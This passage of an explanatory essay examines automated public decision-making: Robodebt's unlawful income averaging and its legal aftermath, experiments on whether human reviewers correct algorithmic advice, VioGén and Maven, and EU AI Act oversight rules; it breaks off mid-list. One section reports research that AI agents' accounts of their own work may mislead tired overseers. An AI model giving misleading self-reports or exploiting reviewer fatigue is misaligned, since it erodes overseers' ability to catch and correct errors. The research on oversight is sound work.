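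The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was by then looking into the scheme. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could average income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave this opinion to the Ombudsman and held back the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always included that step.

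In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then used his report to answer critics, including a Senate committee.

### Rulings that helped one person at a time

People with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because a tribunal member held that averaging alone could not prove what they had earned. Human Services corrected those debts as the tribunal directed, but it did not appeal the decisions and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few people heard about them. People who knew how to appeal had a practical way to get a decision changed, but many of those affected never challenged their debts. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) uses Robodebt to show this weakness of relying on individual appeals.

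One ruling in 2018 did reach the Department of Social Services. It drew on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, and it prompted the department to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August the firm sent draft advice that averaging employers' figures in this way was not permissible, but the department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

Two Federal Court cases forced a change. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that there was no statutory basis for treating averaged income as actual income. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He agreed in September that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government announced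 on 19 November that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Eight days later it consented to court orders in the second case, Amato's. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports that the orders called the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational" in the legal sense.

### Refunds, findings and a second settlement

In May 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel those still unpaid. It settled a class action that November, adding about A$112 million in compensation. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought its flaws should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials. But he saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy.

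The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in 2022, had much more evidence. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and said that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs had failed to hinder the scheme. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

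Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but began to do so in April 2025 and reported in March 2026. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the 2015 Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, and attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was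 too weak.

The new evidence also reopened the class action. In June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a larger one (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation and covers a new claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme, since many deaths connected to these debts have been documented.

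Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people have registered. If all of them qualify, they will receive an average of about A$3,500 each after the litigation funder takes its commission. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that fixed payments will be made from October 2026 to March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

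### How much opacity mattered

Seeing what was wrong with averaging did not require technical skill. The lawyers at Social Services recognised the problem from a description of the plan, before the system was built, and Centrelink staff, tribunal members and welfare groups recognised it later. The Ombudsman examined the system's rules and still concluded that they produced accurate debts, so even a readable system and an official responsible for reading it were not enough to catch the problem.

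The people who received the debts were much less able to see what had happened. Their notices did not explain the calculation, and the Royal Commission found that it was virtually impossible to work out from the department's documents. Even people who confirmed their annual income online got no warning that the system would average it. But this opacity came from the department's choices about what to tell people, and a worked example in the letter would have removed most of it.

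*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a more technical diagnosis by Kereopa-Yorke and others, who blame the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its operation. In their view, the scheme had no register of sources, no channel for escalating problems and no published criteria for testing a decision. These safeguards would have helped recipients and their lawyers, but they would probably have done less to change the behaviour of officials, who already had written legal advice, tribunal rulings and complaints from staff. Human Services disregarded the rulings, and Social Services hid the advice from the Ombudsman.

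Robodebt therefore does not refute premise 2 of the argument, since one readable system does not show how many others are opaque. It does show that people can lose control of a system that anyone could understand. Human Services could always stop the system, as it did when it paused it in 2017. But the Cabinet committee had approved a policy that its papers misdescribed, so it could not direct what the department was actually doing. Parliament had passed a law based on actual fortnightly income, but the department applied a different rule for four years. Recipients could, at best, correct their own cases.

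The case also suggests that a government can become dependent on an automated system even when its staff still have the skills to do the work. Human Services still had officers who knew how to verify income, and it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff anyway when the online system failed. The scheme was hard to give up because the government had already counted the money in its budget and because it was embarrassing to admit that the debts were unlawful.

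### Whether Robodebt says anything about AI

Robodebt did not learn from data or make predictions, so it is reasonable to call it a failure of administration rather than of AI. BTW Media argues that the decisive defect came before the software, and that automation only made it repeatable. The 2015 trials support this view because they included a manual version, in which staff also relied on employers' figures to raise debts when people did not respond.

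This seems right about the cause, but "only" understates what automation contributed. The department went from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week, about fifty times as many. Officers checking files by hand would have reached far fewer people before the complaints began, and some would have noticed that a recipient had been out of work for half the year. The pressures that kept the scheme going, such as promised savings and fear of bad news, would be just as strong around a machine-learning model. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which did involve such a model, officials also had a financial reason to pursue wrongful debts.

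The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when a decision is automated, give them a clear path to review and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. These measures would help with systems whose workings are hidden, but Robodebt's use of income averaging was public knowledge by early 2017. Other recommendations fit Robodebt better: attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing important tribunal decisions and obliging departments to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

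An opaque model would have made several of the events that ended Robodebt less likely. If the department had used a neural network to estimate each person's fortnightly income from their age, occupation and work history, lawyers could still have objected that the law requires actual income rather than an estimate. But the department could have answered with accuracy statistics, which are harder for a lawyer or tribunal member to dismiss than annual income divided by 26. Amato could still have used her payslips to show that her debt was wrong, because earnings are recorded independently of the model, whereas a parent with a high risk score for child neglect has no comparable evidence to show.

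Group action would also have been harder against a neural network. In 2021 the Federal Court could declare a whole class of debts invalid because they shared one simple defect, and the government could identify and refund them. A neural network might have made different errors for different people, leaving courts to review cases one by one. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which compares legal challenges to automated decisions, lists an Indiana case that failed when the challengers had no access to evidence about the system. It also lists a California case in which the challengers had no such access but the state still reversed mass lockouts from benefits, so visible harm can sometimes be enough. It codes Robodebt as a success with full access, but much of that access came from a Royal Commission that began almost three years after the government stopped using income averaging.

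An opaque model would also have given officials a better excuse. Murphy could write that the flaw in averaging should have been obvious, and the later misfeasance claim relied on what officials knew or chose to ignore. If nobody could have explained the model, more officials could have said, perhaps truthfully, that they had not known it was wrong.

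## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a machine

After failures like those in the Netherlands and Australia, governments usually promise that a person will review the machine's outputs. Review improves the results only if reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. A reviewer who approves everything only adds delay, and one who rejects outputs at random makes the results worse.

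Besides automation bias, researchers look for algorithm aversion in reviewers, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They also look for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype.

### Dutch civil servants and advice about teachers

In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments they ran in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about school teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had. If people defer to machines in particular, the algorithm group should have followed the prediction more often.

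It did not in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. Again there was no automation bias, and this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, because all the civil servants had lived through the scandal. If the explanation is right, the effect may fade as officials' memory of the scandal fades.

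The design measures only whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust an expert. Someone who deferred to both equally would show no automation bias on this test but would still let the machine's mistakes through.

### How a risk score changes the decision

Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied risk scores like those American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. In an experiment published in 2019, online workers read profiles of defendants and estimated the risk of releasing each one. People who saw the algorithm's score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

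In 2021 Green and Chen published a larger experiment with 2,140 members of the public, which separated predictions from decisions. A judge has to weigh the risk of release against a person's liberty, and an official awarding government loans has to weigh the risk of default against the applicant's need. Seeing a score changed how people weighed these factors. In the court setting, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid.

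The participants were not judges or loan officers, and professionals might keep more closely to a programme's aims. Still, the loan result shows a loss of control that a check on accuracy would miss. Every prediction could become more accurate while the programme lent less, without any minister having decided that it should.

### Overseers of a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It took place in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided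 how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked somebody who had done well.

One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the remaining 477 from a "generic" model that considered both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They also showed the professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, which is more than the Dutch tax authority showed its reviewers.

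The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They favoured women over men when working alone, showed no such preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. They also disadvantaged Italians when using the generic model. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

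Yet Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. The two findings are compatible because advice that people mostly ignore can still shift the overall result if it always points in the same direction.

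It is less clear that the professionals followed the model's advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. But a person who consistently prefers men will agree more often with a model that prefers men, even if the advice has no effect. In the data, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with either model or with no model.

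Nobody in the experiment lost money by discriminating, so the payments gave people a reason to follow a biased model that predicted well. Real employers can create the same pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

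### Cadets, pathologists and law students

Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst and some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer.

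In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and cadets did so in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing.

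Kahn and colleagues are cautious in crediting the cadets' education because they did not randomly assign anyone to it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52% for the public, though the researchers adjusted for this. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people learned a lot about AI in between.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone whose first answer already agreed with the AI could count as rejecting it. This seems to have happened, because the analysis has 1,592 trials, and five easy rounds for 702 people, with AI advice in 45% of rounds, would give about 1,580 in total. Leaving out the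 cases of agreement would have produced far fewer.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment on pathologists' judgements in which time pressure drew participants' final answers closer to the AI's suggestion. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, though this may also have led them to ignore good advice.

The most encouraging result comes from a court. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files of about 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% it should have refused, in another 10% it should have reduced the sum,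 and 32% contained errors that the creditor should first have corrected. (The sample contains no refused requests, so it cannot show how many bad ones the attorneys caught.)

The team then built an assistant from large language models that checks each requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but followed some of them.

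Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant to make checking easy. A highlighted passage lets a reviewer check a claim against the file, whereas a fluent explanation mainly gives the reviewer a reason to agree. Highlighting works here because the file contains the answer, but a caseworker can't look up whether a family with a high risk score will harm a child next year. The students also had more time and resources than court staff, and volunteers in a trial may pay closer attention than staff who review dozens of files a day.

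### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments made different comparisons, so a person could pass one test and fail another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine with a human expert, the Joint Research Centre compared one model with another, and Green and Chen compared people who had a score with the score alone.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments. The review found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Performance fell on decision tasks but improved on tasks that involved creating something. Combining people with AI also lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, and raised it when the AI was not. This makes sense if people cannot tell when to trust the machine, since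 they then reject some of a good model's correct answers. It also means that a better model can make human review less useful. But a team can do worse than its better member would alone and still do better than an unaided official.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. For *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline public servants about how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. However, people may not notice themselves deferring, and they have reason not to admit it.

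These results give qualified support to premise 3, which holds that reviewers cannot reliably correct outputs. Several groups of reviewers failed to separate good advice from bad, though the results do not show that officials believe whatever a computer tells them. Reviewers succeeded most clearly where they could check each claim against a document.

### Spanish police and the VioGén score

There is less evidence from real agencies, because they seldom know which outputs were wrong. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software converts the answers into a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers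 left the level unchanged in about 95% of cases.

This may be rubber-stamping, or officers may leave the level alone because they agree with it. They supply the answers used to compute it, so an officer who is worried about a woman has already had some influence on her score. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow women with the same computed score and see whether those whose level an officer had raised were in more danger than those whose level was left alone.

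Deaths alone are not enough to judge whether police officers correct VioGén's risk ratings. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings found 55 in which VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. Those ratings were disastrously wrong, but most women in the system have low ratings, so many of the deaths would fall in that group even if the model were fairly accurate. The figure also leaves out what the officers could have seen at the time.

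The ban on lowering a score is easy to justify, because a woman may be killed if an officer underestimates how dangerous a man is. But it also means that human review can correct only scores that are too low. If the software overstates the danger in many cases, the police have less protection to give each woman.

### Target selection with Maven

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them.

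*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. Without the number of reviewers and the hours they worked, nobody outside the military can calculate how much attention each target received.

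A strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The cause remains in dispute. Keating thinks outdated data in the system is the likely explanation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on US officials, that attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That would help if outdated data was the problem, but it does not establish who should have noticed the problem before the strike.

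Earlier reports about Israel's Lavender system, used in Gaza, are similarly contested. Keating repeats a finding by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong in up to 10% of cases. Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the problem was mainly the policy, and more careful operators would not have fixed it.

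A person can also introduce an AI error before formal review starts. CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an entirely false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI's help. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. The commanders who read the report believed they were reviewing a human colleague's work.

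Distrust of a machine can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### What two minutes per case allows

Ordinary agencies also face the problem of pace. Suppose a benefits agency has ten reviewers who each work 35 hours a week, and its software produces 10,000 decisions a week for them to approve. The reviewers have 21,000 minutes between them, or 2.1 minutes per case, with no allowance for meetings, breaks or telephone calls.

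Suppose also that 2% of the outputs are wrong and that reviewers catch 30% of those. Each week, they stop 60 of the 200 wrong decisions and let 140 through. Over a year, that comes to 7,280 wrong decisions, each approved by an official. Both rates are illustrative, and an agency would have to measure its own.

The calculation so far overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly changed just 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they would add 98 errors, for a total of 238, which is more than if the agency had sent everything out unreviewed. With a catch rate of 30%, review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of the correct outputs.

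More time per case would probably help, but it is expensive because it requires more reviewers. Instead of ten reviewers, the agency would need about 19 to spend four minutes on each case, as Los Angeles court attorneys do on debt cases. It would need about 67 to spend 14.1 minutes, the time Worledge's research assistants took per case to apply their guidelines thoroughly. If the agency lost half of its ten reviewers, the rest would have about one minute per case.

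The agency could instead take 1,000 cases at random and give each one 21 minutes. Even perfect reviewers would find only about 20 of the week's 200 errors, but they would learn that the error rate was between about 1% and 3%, and what kinds of mistake the software was making. This could prevent far more harm than spending two minutes on every case, but only if somebody had the authority to correct the software or suspend it.

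### How supervising agents may erode skill

The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the catch rate falls as people who supervise AI agents keep using them.

An AI agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission. Reviewers grow tired of this and stop paying attention to what they approve. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Reading more of the agent's account of its own work does not always help, because that account may be misleading.

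Reviewers may also gradually lose the skill they need to correct a machine. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, yet they must take over in the rare and difficult cases it cannot handle. A caseworker who has approved an AI agent's assessments for three years may no longer be able to make one from scratch, and one hired after the agent was introduced may never have learned how.

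Mitchell and colleagues add that bad supervision could feed back into the software. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate their systems. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the next version may produce more of them, even if no developer intends it.

They propose a long list of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them:

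- **Friction.** Reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or must verify something specific before a consequential step.
- **Fewer, better approvals.** The agent has fixed limits on what it may do alone and presents related actions together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Planted errors.** Managers insert known mistakes into the agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. A miss can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.
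- **Rotation and unaided practice.** Staff move between tasks, take enforced breaks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Incentives.** Reviewers do not benefit from approving, and managers do not judge them by the volume they get through.

Planted errors look especially useful to a government because they would replace the assumed 30% with a measurement. If reviewers missed 70 of 100 planted mistakes, the agency could no longer call its review a safeguard. However, invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and the agency must make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the results to judge staff performance.

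Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will handle agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and no interface cures exhaustion. They also reject the claim that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, because systems trained on human ratings inherit the raters' weaknesses.

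Their paper collects evidence from aviation, medicine, programming and psychology and contains no new experiment. Some of that evidence is preliminary, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of the studies followed benefits caseworkers for several years to see whether they became worse at catching errors. The loss of skill is likely enough that an agency should guard against it, but its speed and size in government work are unknown. The remedies also take time, which agencies usually hope to save by buying an agent.

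### Green's demand for proof before adoption

In a 2022 review, Ben Green, who co-authored the risk-score experiments, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials remain free to depart from its output, and others require meaningful human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, which Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, calls "an uninterrogated assumption".

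He argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. They give an agency a reason to adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who signed the decision, though that official may have had two minutes to review it and no power to change the model. Wilson and colleagues call the use of "human in the loop" as a reassuring label "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

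Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before the system went into use. This goes further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that someone be able to oversee the system.

One objection is that governments have never demanded such proof of the officials who now make these decisions. Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own biases, and a strict test for software could keep a worse human process in place. An agency could answer this objection by comparing three arrangements on the same cases: officials alone, the software alone, and the two together. The comparison would also show whether human review made the software's results worse.

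The Los Angeles trial suggests that such a test is affordable, since it needed 66 students and a set of cases whose correct answers the researchers had already established. Making the test realistic is harder. An agency that tests attentive volunteers with plenty of time will learn little about tired staff with a weekly quota, so it would need to run the trial at the workload it intends to impose and repeat it after staff have used the system for a year or two.

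## The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 14 obliges suppliers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, and other articles oblige agencies to assign suitable people to do so. The Act does not require an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors, as Green would require. For benefit systems, the oversight duties begin only in December 2027. Until then, claimants depend mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone.

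### Which government systems count as high-risk

Under the Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, and the deployer is whoever uses it. A city that buys a fraud model is a deployer, while one that has its own model developed, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, is both provider and deployer.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the list includes systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. It also includes systems for examining asylum claims, grading students and predicting who will become a victim of crime. The Act does not apply to purely military or national security systems, so a European equivalent of Maven would be exempt.

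Some systems that harm claimants may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. Robodebt would probably not qualify, because people had written every step of the calculation. A supplier might also argue that a fraud score only selects claims for checking and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. That argument seems weak, because a flag is often the first step towards reducing or reclaiming a benefit. The Act's exemption for systems that detect financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring.

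### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The official text of the rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A caseworker treating a high risk score as proof of fraud would be an example of such misuse.

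Paragraph 3 requires the strength of the measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. It can also specify a measure for the agency to carry out, such as having a second official confirm every refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do:

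- **Understand** the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies.
- **Notice over-reliance**, by remaining aware of automation bias.
- **Interpret** the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available.
- **Override** the system, by disregarding or reversing an output or deciding not to use the system in a particular case.
- **Stop** it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

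The last two abilities amount to control, although Article 14 is titled "Human oversight". But they cover only single outputs and whether the system runs. The article does not give the overseer power to change the model or the policy behind it. Stopping the system helps claimants only if the agency can do the work some other way. If the agency needs a fraud score before it can pay an applicant, stopping the system without a manual process to replace it would leave people without money.

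Paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". If Spain's VioGén counts as an AI system, it would fall under the entry on predicting victims of crime. Police officers can raise its scores but not lower them, so they cannot override every output. Spain could still argue that this limit is proportionate.

Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. An agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person missed 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 9%. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities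 from the rule where they consider it disproportionate. These are the public bodies most likely to use the technology.

### What the agency has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* contains most of an agency's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority. An agency that kept using such a system, as Australia's Department of Human Services did after losing at the tribunal, would breach this duty.

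Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. They must tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. They must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for benefit disputes, which in Australia and the Netherlands reached back years.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a public agency to assess how a system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers how, how often and for how long the agency will use the system, whom it may harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. The agency has to describe its oversight but does not have to show that it works. The duty also applies to private companies that provide public services, and the European Commission's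 *Recital 96* gives housing and social services as examples. The agency sends its results to the supervisory authority and can start using the system without approval.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, whereas the duties on providers are uniform so that products can circulate freely across the EU. If that is right, a member state could go further and demand proof of effective review from its own agencies, though probably not from their suppliers.

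People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects if they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, points out that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

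### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers any software that processes personal data, so Robodebt's simple arithmetic would have counted as automated processing. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the last exception.

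In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

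The court said that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It held that producing the score met all three conditions, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would not know enough to explain it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it binds organisations even when nobody invokes it.

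Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might fall outside Article 22 if banks often departed from the score. The court did not specify the percentage of cases in which banks must follow a score for it to count as a decision.

### How the Dutch regulator applies the ruling

The case mattered to the Dutch tax authority, which uses automated selection to decide which tax returns and benefit claims to check. The state's lawyer advised that such selection was probably automated decision-making, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025).

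The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took a milder view in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that selecting somebody for a check is a decision under Article 22, but thought the effect is usually not significant, because anyone who claims money from the state can expect questions about the claim. The effect would be significant if someone received an unannounced home visit purely because a computer had selected them. It might also be significant if someone were selected year after year, or if scores were automatically shared with other bodies.

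In the regulator's opinion, an agency can select cases by risk without a special law if it meets five conditions:

1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
2. It periodically checks whether discrimination is occurring anyway.
3. The selection has no consequences for a person until an official has intervened in a meaningful way.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
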